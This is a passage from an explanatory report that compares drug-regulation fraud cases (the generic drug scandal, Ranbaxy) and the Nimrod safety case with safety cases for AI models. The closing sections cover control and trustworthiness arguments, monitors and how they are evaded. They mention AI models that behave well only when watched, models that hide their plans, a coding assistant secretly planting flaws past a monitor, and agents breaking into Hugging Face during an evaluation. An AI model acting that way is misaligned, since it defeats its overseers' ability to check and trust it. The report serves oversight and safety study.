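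In July 1989 an FDA investigator visited a third company, Par, and asked to see a sample kept from a test of its generic version of Maxzide, another blood pressure drug. An employee handed over a sample from current production instead, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

The scandal came to light through private investigators rather than FDA's ordinary review of applications. Mylan, a generic manufacturer that suspected FDA of favouring its rivals, hired the investigators, who searched an FDA chemist's rubbish. Their evidence led FDA to wrongdoing by an employee and then to "wholesale fraud" at a number of companies, according to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014). An FDA employee had also sold companies' confidential formulas to their competitors. The Office of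 Inspector General at HHS, FDA's parent department, found that weak internal controls at FDA had allowed staff to give some companies preferential treatment.

By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments and eleven generic companies had falsified data. Courts eventually convicted 22 companies and 70 people from the industry and the FDA, and fines totaled $50 million, according to Lachman Consultants' *Whoda Thunk* (2014).

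Despite the fraud, when FDA tested samples of 30 of the most frequently prescribed generics, only 1.1% failed to comply, its commissioner told Congress (Los Angeles Times, 1989). He described the problems as no more severe than those found in routine checks of drug companies. But at least seven of the top 20 generic companies showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws, according to Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*. FDA also inspected a dozen manufacturers it already suspected and found only two free of problems, according to Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*.

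A company can therefore forge its records and still sell a sound product. But laboratory tests of a tablet do not measure how much of the drug reaches a patient's blood. That requires studies in people, and the companies had faked some of them, so FDA could not rely on the 1.1% figure alone. It downgraded products from Vitarine, Par and two other companies from "bioequivalent" to "inequivalent" and began to withdraw their approvals, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Downgrading Bioequivalence Ratings of Four Firms' Generic Drugs*.

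### Suspending review after a lie

FDA set out its response in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), now known as the Application Integrity Policy. If a company's wrongful acts raise a significant question about its data, FDA ordinarily stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it has investigated whether the data are reliable.

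If FDA finds that fraud has made the data in an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses approval, or begins to withdraw approval already granted, even if the company offers better data as an amendment. The company has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its chief executive or an equivalent officer has to certify that the new one is true. Without this rule, a company could submit false data and replace it with real data only if someone noticed.

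The company also has to win back FDA's trust. It must remove everyone involved from authority over matters that FDA regulates, and it should hire outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing. FDA should receive the consultants' reports at the same time as the company, so that managers can't soften the findings first. FDA then inspects the company again, looking for "positive evidence" that its data are reliable.

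One commenter on the draft policy objected that it would delay applications unrelated to the fraud. FDA replied in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) that, in its experience, every company that had made illegal payments to FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent data, and that fraud or discrepancies in one application usually led investigators to more in others. In the previous section's incentive model, the policy raises the penalty for forgery, because a company with 20 pending applications that forges one test to save money risks delaying all 20.

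FDA also rejected a proposal to suspend review only when a company intended to deceive. It reasoned that careless data can be as unreliable as fraudulent data, so a pattern of honest errors can be enough to suspend review. FDA might let a company correct a single clerical error without a new application. If a regulator applied this policy to AI, Anthropic's repeated accidental exposure of reasoning to graders could justify a closer look at its other claims, even though nobody had lied.

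The policy is not binding law, and FDA managers can keep reviewing an important new treatment while they investigate the data. In 1991, FDA also lacked the power to ban people or companies from the industry. Congress granted that power in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992.

Under that act, FDA must permanently bar ("debar") anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the approval or regulation of drugs. The ban covers any job at a drug company, and a federal appeals court remarked that it would cover even a cafeteria cook, according to a 1997 article by FDA. A company that employs a debarred person risks a fine of up to $1 million, and every drug application must include a signed statement that no debarred person worked on it. A debarred person may be able to return after giving substantial help in prosecuting others, which makes it riskier for colleagues to rely on each other's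 silence.

FDA had debarred 38 people by 1997, and the total for activities related to drug applications had reached 150 by November 2025, according to Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025). Companies have less to fear, because the act lets FDA bar them only from applying for generic approvals, and in early 2026 FDA's published list of debarred companies was empty. Debarment mainly deters the people who would have to sign forged records, and a company cannot easily compensate an employee for losing a career.

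### Ranbaxy

In August 2005, with all of these rules in force, FDA received information suggesting fraudulent manufacturing at two Indian factories of Ranbaxy, a large generic drug company. Inspectors visited in February 2006. Much of what they found concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its quality. In these tests, a manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity, tests them at intervals, for example after three, six, nine and 12 months, and uses the results to support the expiry date on the packet.

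At the Paonta Sahib factory, inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, with no record of which samples they were or how long they had been there. Drugs usually degrade more slowly in the cold, so refrigeration can make a drug appear to last longer than it does. Ranbaxy later counted 239 such samples used for its American applications and estimated that some had been refrigerated for up to 201 days, as FDA (2009) wrote in a letter to the company.

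Ranbaxy had also reported that tests took place months apart when staff had done them on the same day or within a few days. To an FDA reviewer, measurements from a single week would look like a year of steady quality.

Ranbaxy's audit of its pending applications found 2,257 wrong test dates and 1,385 wrong results. In a separate check of 129 refrigerated samples, all 171 test reports needed new dates, yet Ranbaxy reported that every sample had met its specifications. Most of the dates could therefore have been false without changing whether the drug passed. But for another product, Ranbaxy had reported a pass for an impurity that exceeded the limit.

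Ranbaxy's corrections were also unreliable. After it sent FDA the true test dates for two drugs in August 2006, it kept submitting the false ones in annual reports. In 2007 it sent FDA two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Both sets showed that three people had prepared, checked and approved them, but some dates and results differed between the sets. Only the first set disclosed that samples had been kept cold for up to 116 days.

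FDA caught another set of false records at Batamandi, a plant within the Paonta Sahib site, by comparing them with the log that security guards kept at the gate. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) describes 14 instances in which employees signed that they had checked equipment cleaning when the gate log showed they were not at the plant. Other employees signed for production steps that took place after they had gone home.

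Ranbaxy replied that the guards' log was not meant to be accurate, but used the same log to show that one employee had been present on other days. It said that another employee had believed he could verify work without being there, and had asked a colleague to bring the records to him in a different building. FDA answered that reading a cleaning record afterwards does not verify the cleaning. The guards had no stake in the drug tests, so their log was better evidence than the production records, although nobody had designed it as evidence.

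In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib and Dewas factories. It exempted capsules of ganciclovir, an antiviral drug, because Ranbaxy was the only supplier, and suggested that an outside party could supervise each batch. A company whose product is hard to replace can therefore escape part of the penalty, and so could developers of widely used AI models. In February 2009 the FDA suspended its normal review of applications containing data from Paonta Sahib under its Application Integrity Policy.

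In January 2012, the Justice Department filed a consent decree (an agreement that becomes a court order once a judge approves it) against the drug maker Ranbaxy. According to the department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the company had backdated tests and submitted test data for samples that did not exist. The decree required Ranbaxy to hire outside experts to audit its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, and create a separate office of data reliability. Each further untrue statement in an application could cost the company up to $3 million, with a limit of $30 million a year, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2012). Ranbaxy also had to withdraw every application containing data from its Batamandi facility and never seek approval for those drugs again, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory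 professionals.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for knowingly making false statements to the FDA. It agreed to pay a $130 million criminal fine, forfeit $20 million and pay $350 million to settle civil claims, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive who had sued as a whistleblower, received about $48.6 million of the settlement. The subsidiary admitted that consultants had warned it of manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005. Prosecutors charged no current or former executives, according to Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013).

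The plea came nearly eight years after the first tip, and the company kept shipping drugs from both factories for about three of those years. Managers who expect to leave before a penalty arrives may care little about its size. The case also depended on inside information, so a reward for whistleblowers is more useful than another form for reviewers to read.

### One laboratory entry

Many of the manufacturing record rules that Ranbaxy broke predate the case. The FDA says records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA), and it completed more detailed guidance on data integrity in 2018.

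Consider an invented entry from a stability test: "Batch 12, six months, impurity 0.42%, limit 0.50%, tested 4 March at 10:15, R. Mehta." Each requirement makes a different kind of false entry harder:

- Attributable means that the entry identifies the person who did the work. If everyone in the laboratory used one password, an inspector could not ask Mehta about the test or check whether he was in the building.
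- Legible means that others can read the entry for as long as the company must keep it. If Mehta corrects 0.42 to 0.44, the first figure must stay readable, so he cannot hide a change by writing over it.
- Contemporaneous means that Mehta records the result when he gets it. This prevents him from running the three-month and six-month tests on one afternoon and spreading the dates afterwards.
- Original means that the company keeps the first record or a true copy, including the instrument's data file. Ranbaxy had written a procedure that let staff record production steps on blank paper and copy them into the official record later. FDA rejected it, partly because staff could then work without the approved instructions in front of them.
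- Accurate means that the entry matches what happened. Ranbaxy's check of its refrigerated samples found 122 instances in which reports gave values that did not match the raw data.

Since 1997, the regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set requirements for electronic records and signatures. The computer system must keep an audit trail, an automatic list of who created, changed or deleted each entry and when. Suppose Mehta's first measurement was 0.58%, above the limit, and he deleted it and tested again until he got 0.42%. The final report would look normal, but the audit trail would show the deleted result. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or review. The system must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another.

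These controls work only if someone examines the underlying data. An inspector has to open the instrument's files to find the 0.58% result and ask why the laboratory ignored it, because the final report shows only 0.42% and a signature. An administrator with the right permissions can defeat the audit trail by switching it off or changing the computer's clock, so companies should give those powers to someone with no stake in the result. The section "Making records hard to invent or backdate" covers other ways to make such logs hard to alter.

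No rule about records would have stopped Vitarine. If Mehta is given another company's drug in his own company's capsule, his entry can meet the first four requirements and report the measurement correctly but still describe the wrong product. The FDA addressed this in 1993 by requiring laboratories to keep samples from bioequivalence studies, so that it could later test whether the drug in the study was the drug in the application. An AI developer could similarly produce genuine logs of tests on a more cautious version of a model than the one it releases.

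Companies that hire outside laboratories can still receive false data. In February 2024 FDA warned medical device manufacturers that it was seeing more applications with unreliable data from outside laboratories, including results that the laboratories had fabricated or copied from tests of other products. In June 2024 it told companies to repeat bioequivalence studies by Synapse Labs, an Indian contractor, because of serious concerns about its data. In 2025 it stopped accepting study data from two Chinese device-testing laboratories after finding false or otherwise invalid data. An applicant chooses and pays its laboratory, so a laboratory that produces convenient results can attract business. Its clients may not know that the results are false, but they still lose the evidence their approvals depend on.

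### Benefits and delay

The best evidence that the burden of proof improved drugs comes from those approved before manufacturers had to show effectiveness. In 1966, the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the agency had judged roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Years of prescribing had not reliably removed the ineffective drugs from use. The review does not show how many of those drugs companies would have developed under the later rule, or how many useful drugs the rule has kept from patients.

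The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, because new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, where the rules were looser. Even so, requiring expensive trials probably discourages companies from developing some useful drugs, especially those with few potential buyers.

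Forgery made the delays worse. FDA approved 720 generic drugs in 1986 and 684 in 1988, but only 265 in 1989 and 60 in 1990, according to figures presented by Senator Orrin Hatch and reported in Pink Sheet. Hatch blamed the fall on FDA's inaction. The burden of proof on manufacturers did not change in those years, so the fall reflects the scandal and the agency's response to it.

The fraud also hurt honest companies. Geneva Pharmaceuticals applied in March 1989 to sell a generic version of Dyazide and waited two years and four months for approval. FDA demanded extra tests, partly because of the fraudulent studies by Bolar and Vitarine, according to Citeline's *Geneva Pharmaceuticals Has First Legitimate AB-Rated Generic Dyazide* (1991). Bolar and Vitarine had already sold their versions.

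Moving the burden of proof to manufacturers gave them a reason to run trials, because they could not sell a drug without evidence. It also gave some of them a reason to fake the evidence, and none of this history shows that it made manufacturers honest. Inspections, whistleblowers and rivals exposed most of the fakes that came to light.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for defined uses. A company that wants to sell a blood pressure drug tests it at set doses in people with high blood pressure, and the label describes the use that the trials support. Doctors may prescribe the drug for something else, but the company still has a specific claim to prove. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may help one person write a letter and another attack a computer network, and evidence about the first use is little help in judging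 the second.

Drug companies and FDA also largely agree on how to test the claim. In a typical bioequivalence study, volunteers take both versions of the drug, and researchers compare the amounts in their blood. FDA usually requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts to lie between 80% and 125%. No test for deceptive behaviour in AI models has a pass mark that is as widely accepted. A developer may carry out every required evaluation honestly and still learn too little, as OpenAI did when its long-task model failed in ways its existing tests had missed.

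FDA has chemists, doctors and inspectors, and it can block a factory's drugs at the border. Even so, *FDA Drug Enforcement Actions* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, raised doubts about how FDA's district offices chose and inspected manufacturers. David Read, who chaired FDA's debarment task force, described drug approval in 1997 as "based on a system of trust", because the agency could not audit every piece of data in hundreds of applications a year. A new AI regulator would depend on trust even more until it had hired people who could read training code and given them access to the logs.

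Drug law also applies before a drug is sold, because a company needs FDA's permission to begin trials in people. A rule that applied only to the release of AI models would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

AI developers could prove more than drug companies can in one respect. A laboratory uses up the tablets it tests and has only a limited reserve, while a developer can store an exact copy of the model and its test settings. A regulator with access to that copy could repeat the evaluations and check that customers received the same version. But the regulator could not learn from the copy what the graders saw during training.

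## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case written to confirm what was already believed

Drug regulators specify many of the tests and records they want. British safety regulators have often asked for something broader, a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### From nuclear plants to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulators had traditionally written detailed rules and checked that companies followed them. With a safety case, the company chooses its own safety measures and has to show that they are enough. Kelly (2011), a safety engineer at the University of York, gave as one reason for this approach that developers know more about their products than regulators do. Courts shift the burden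 of proof in disputes over process patents for much the same reason.

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve. He recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, but he kept some fixed rules.

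Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that fixed rules alone could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. A fixed rule can also be wrong for a particular platform. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a regulation on fire-fighting water that did more harm than good, because operators would have done better to concentrate their limited supply where it mattered.

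An operator cannot run an offshore installation in British waters until HSE has accepted its safety case, so the burden of persuasion is on the operator.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. The first to enter service, in October 1969, was XV230. On 2 September 2006, it refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute, the fire had breached the pressurised hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before landing, and all 14 people on board died.

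The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate why nobody had prevented the accident. His inquiry had no statutory powers and worked from Ministry of Defence (MOD) premises, with some staff on loan from the ministry. But Pennington wrote in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the inquiry's conclusions, and its naming of those at fault, left no doubt about its independence.

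In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. A hot-air duct that could reach 400 degrees ran through the bay, and fuel ignited on an exposed part of the duct. The bay had no fire suppression system.

According to the review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the hazard had built up over 20 years. The manufacturer fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. The manufacturer's successor, British Aerospace, added another duct in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. The ducts put hot metal close to fuel, and the refuelling equipment created a new way for fuel to reach it.

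Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but thought a leaking coupling was a possible alternative source. A competent safety case would have had to address both sources, because either would have put fuel next to the same duct.

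### How the safety case was written and signed off

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started the year before, when XV230 had already been in service for more than 30 years. The work finished in 2005 and cost £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

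BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The categories overlapped, and the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, H73, was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems recommended further work only in vague terms.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems' representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

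The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Such ratings usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so underestimating the likelihood can make even a catastrophic fire look acceptable. The team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", according to Army Technology. He said it should have chosen a higher grade, which would have required further action.

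In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The rule required the MOD to have a safety case, but the Nimrods kept flying by default while theirs was unfinished. An offshore operator, by contrast, cannot start work until its safety case is accepted. The MOD also owned the aircraft, needed them for operations and decided whether the evidence was good enough, so it had to prove them safe only to itself.

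### Genuine records of poor work

Ranbaxy's employees signed for checks they had not made, but Haddon-Cave's main criticisms of the Nimrod safety case did not concern invented tests or false dates. He described its production as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". When BAE Systems marked hazard H73 as "Open", the entry was accurate, because nobody had resolved the hazard. Its representatives' conduct at the handover meetings was closer to deceit, but the customer could have discovered it by reading the reports.

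Controls against forgery would therefore have helped little. An engineer can write "H73: Open" legibly, under his own name and on the correct date, and the record will meet every rule for good laboratory entries. To find the problem, a reviewer has to understand what the entry means and ask why the aircraft is still flying.

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment for roughly the first 20 of those years and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without raising alarm. If, for example, one leak in 500 started a fire, the chance of seeing 100 leaks and no fire would be about 82%, so people can easily come to think of leaks as harmless.

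The assumption also affected where people looked. An engineer can collect design documents and old certificates to show that an aircraft is safe, but to find out how it could catch fire, they would have to trace the fuel pipes and ask maintenance crews where they leak. According to Haddon-Cave, nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, their home base, helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

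Contracting out the work made this worse. BAE Systems knew the design, but its customer had more recent experience of flying and repairing the aircraft. BAE was also assessing design decisions its predecessors had made, which gave it a reason not to look too hard for flaws. In Haddon-Cave's words, the project team "outsourced its thinking".

The MOD was under pressure to save money. *The Nimrod Review* recounts that the organisation supporting its equipment had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had already warned of staff shortages and declining experience in the Nimrod force. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. Finishing the document became the goal, which managers could measure more easily than whether anyone had understood the hazards.

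The same problems had appeared on the railways. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Poor work also changes the incentives described in the section on courts. Suppose a thorough hazard analysis costs a company 10 and a superficial one costs 3. The superficial analysis contains no false statements, so no penalty for forgery, however large, deters it. If a rejected safety case costs the company 20 in delays, the superficial analysis is cheaper unless the chance of rejection exceeds (10 − 3)/20, or 35%. That chance is close to zero when reviewers sign reports they have not read.

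### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. The MOD's standard defined a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe. He proposed replacing this with "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British legal test, further precautions are required unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The new definition gives an author more room to report that a risk is still too high.

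He also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write risk cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. Each type of aircraft would have one risk case and one register of risks, which the regulator would own. The documents would be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. He complained that existing safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that consultants made them long partly to justify their invoices.

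A safety case can be short and still direct inspectors to the detailed records they need to detect forgery. In the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, Cullen thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and where readers could find the details. An inspector can then read the argument in an afternoon and choose which raw records to examine.

Diagrams can hide gaps as well as long documents can. Many safety case writers use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of chart that divides a main claim into smaller claims and connects each to evidence. Tim Kelly, who had written extensively about the method, warned about charts in which the only support for the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated is a reference to the hazard log. Such a chart looks complete even if the log contains an unresolved hazard like H73. Kelly also observed that organisations often have someone to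 write the safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

The government announced a new military aviation authority in December 2009, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), and the authority began work the following April. This partly addressed the problem that the ministry had to satisfy only itself. The MOD reviewed and rejected another proposal, risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. Consultants earned more than £3 million from a second Nimrod safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, although Haddon-Cave recommended spending less on consultants.

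### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks poor execution is only part of the problem. Her best-known criticism, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), appeared two years after the Nimrod review. She argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because an author who has to argue that a system is safe begins with the conclusion. Her objections echo Haddon-Cave's, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out, but she applied them to safety cases in general.

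*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. To counter this bias, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that authors search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they resolved each one. For the claim that fuel cannot ignite in the Nimrod's dry bay, the defeaters would include a leaking coupling, an overflow during refuelling and a gap in the duct's insulation. Each would need separate evidence against it, and 30 years of safe flight would not rule out any of them. But an author who wants to finish quickly can still list only weak defeaters.

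Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a problem and argued that a capable regulator is the remedy. He wrote that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously and that, at least in the past, their staff had higher status and pay than their American counterparts. He considered Nimrod a seriously flawed version of the system and thought Leveson relied on it too heavily. His defence of safety cases depends on reviewers having the time, expertise and authority to reject one. The MOD had an independent adviser, but the adviser's signature gave false reassurance.

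Leveson compared safety cases with the United States Navy's approach to its nuclear submarines, which relies much more on prescribed requirements. Wilkinson replied that the Navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies operate offshore installations that differ in design and equipment. Detailed rules work better when one organisation runs many nearly identical machines.

They also disagreed about accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her. But the HSE statistics he cited begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they cannot show whether accidents fell at its introduction. Zotov went further than Wilkinson, claiming that the North Sea's recurring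 major accidents had stopped since the regime began.

Even if Zotov is right, the absence of disasters is limited evidence that safety cases work. An industry that averages one major disaster every 15 years has about a 26% chance of going 20 years without one, even if a new law makes no difference. Statistics on everyday injuries don't resolve this, because a platform where few workers slip or fall can still be at risk of an explosion. Operators also changed their equipment and practices after Piper Alpha for reasons other than the safety case requirement, and there is no otherwise identical region without safety cases to compare with the North Sea.

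The best study Wilkinson could cite was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British offshore rules. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because some had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings describe people's opinions of safety cases and don't show how many accidents they prevented. Almost two decades later, *Safety Cases* (2021), by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, still found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve.

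## Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began proposing safety cases for AI while safety engineers were still arguing about whether such cases prevented accidents in other industries. The idea appealed to researchers partly because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer.

In 2023, a few outside groups were testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and some people thought a company should be free to release any model in which the testers found nothing wrong. Critics pointed out that this put the burden of proof on a small team of testers. If the testers ran out of time or failed to think of the right test, they would find nothing, and everyone would treat the model as safe. The critics wanted developers to present evidence of safety instead, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

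*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a proposal for regulation. A regulator would list the risks that matter and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. The paper gave illustrative limits of one in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, one in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The proposal was modelled on industries such as nuclear energy, where companies must show that a reactor design is expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

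The nuclear limit is an annual rate, but the illustrative AI limits have no time period. A risk of one in 100,000 per month adds up to about one in 830 over ten years, so a regulator would have to specify the period before anyone could tell whether a developer had met the limit.

Testing alone could not prove that a risk is this small. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 300,000 random trials without a fault. If customers then use the model ten million times, a fault just below that rate would still appear about 100 times. Random trials also don't measure the risk from attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

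Wasil and colleagues wanted developers to provide several kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs. For example, a novice helps train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned to do the task properly or only to give answers the novice would believe. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. A developer might build two models that behave identically in tests, though one follows instructions only when there are signs that it is being watched, and then check whether its tools can tell them apart. Developmental evidence concerns the training process, and includes the claim that no grader saw the chain of thought.

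The proposal also covered operational evidence about the company, including its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies. Much of this would be evidence that the company had followed its procedures. For example, a company could use dated records to prove that it had rehearsed shutting a model down, but not that the shutdown would work in a real emergency.

Anthropic included a similar requirement in its policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, quotes a commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Under this policy, Anthropic decides what is acceptable, rather than a regulator as Wasil and colleagues wanted.

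### From claim to evidence

A safety case makes a claim, such as "this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe", and supports it with an argument and evidence for each step. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how to write one for an AI system.

The developer first describes the setting in which the system will operate and the whole system, including the models, the software around them and the people who review the models' work. The developer then specifies which outcomes would count as a catastrophe, such as the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves cannot steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into parts and argues that no part is likely to cause any of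 these outcomes, either alone or by interacting with other parts.

The claim covers a limited period, which Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window. To keep using the system after that, the developer needs a new assessment. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe in one window, with lower limits for worse catastrophes.

They group the possible arguments into four types:

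- **Inability:** The model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A team of testers works out how someone might use the model to cause it, and designs easier tasks that anyone attempting it would first have to manage. If the model fails those tasks even after training on them, the developer concludes that it could not do the harder thing. The testers may have missed a method, or someone may later build software that makes the model more capable.
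- **Control:** The model could cause the outcome if nothing restrained it, but monitoring, restricted access and other measures prevent it. The developer assumes that some models and users will try as hard as they can, and shows that they fail.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as intended. The evidence comes from its behaviour in many different situations. The argument fails if a rare input sets off bad behaviour that no test triggered, or if the model is behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.
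- **Deference:** AI advisers, which the developer has separately shown to be trustworthy and at least as reliable as human experts, judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to move down this list as models became more capable. OpenAI's account of its practice in November 2026 roughly fits this. During training, the company relies heavily on isolating and monitoring its models because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment, and it relies more on alignment once a model has broader access.

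The four types of argument need different records. For an inability argument, the developer has to prove that staff tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, because a capable model can fail a badly run test. For a control argument, it has to prove that the safeguards were running. A trustworthiness argument depends most on how the developer trained the model, because training affects whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere.

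Clymer and colleagues also rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would work for very powerful models. None received the top rating on all three. One of the best overall relies on the model reasoning in text that people can read. A developer cannot safely use this argument if training taught the model to hide its plans.

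### A small safety case, step by step

Suppose a company wants its employees to use a new AI coding assistant for six months. The company most fears that the assistant will secretly plant a dangerous flaw in its software that reaches customers, and it has to show that the chance of this is below 0.1%. It can't argue that the assistant is unable to plant such a flaw, because the assistant is good enough at programming to do so. The company therefore bases its case on both the assistant's trustworthiness and its own control over the assistant.

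| Step in the argument | Evidence | Process claims it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Only employees use the assistant, for six months | Access settings and logs | Staff did not give anyone else access |
| The assistant is unlikely to try to plant a flaw | Its actions and reasoning in many test tasks | Staff tested the version now in use, reported every result and kept the test tasks out of training |
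| The monitor would probably catch an attempt | The share of deliberate flaws the monitor caught in trials | Staff ran the trials as described, the monitor is switched on, and no grader saw the chain of thought in training |
| The total risk is below 0.1% | A calculation from the two estimates above | None of its own, but it inherits all of those above |

Say the company estimates a 2% chance that the assistant will try to plant a flaw during the six months, and a 3% chance that an attempt would get past the monitor. Multiplying them gives a risk of 0.06%, which is within the limit.

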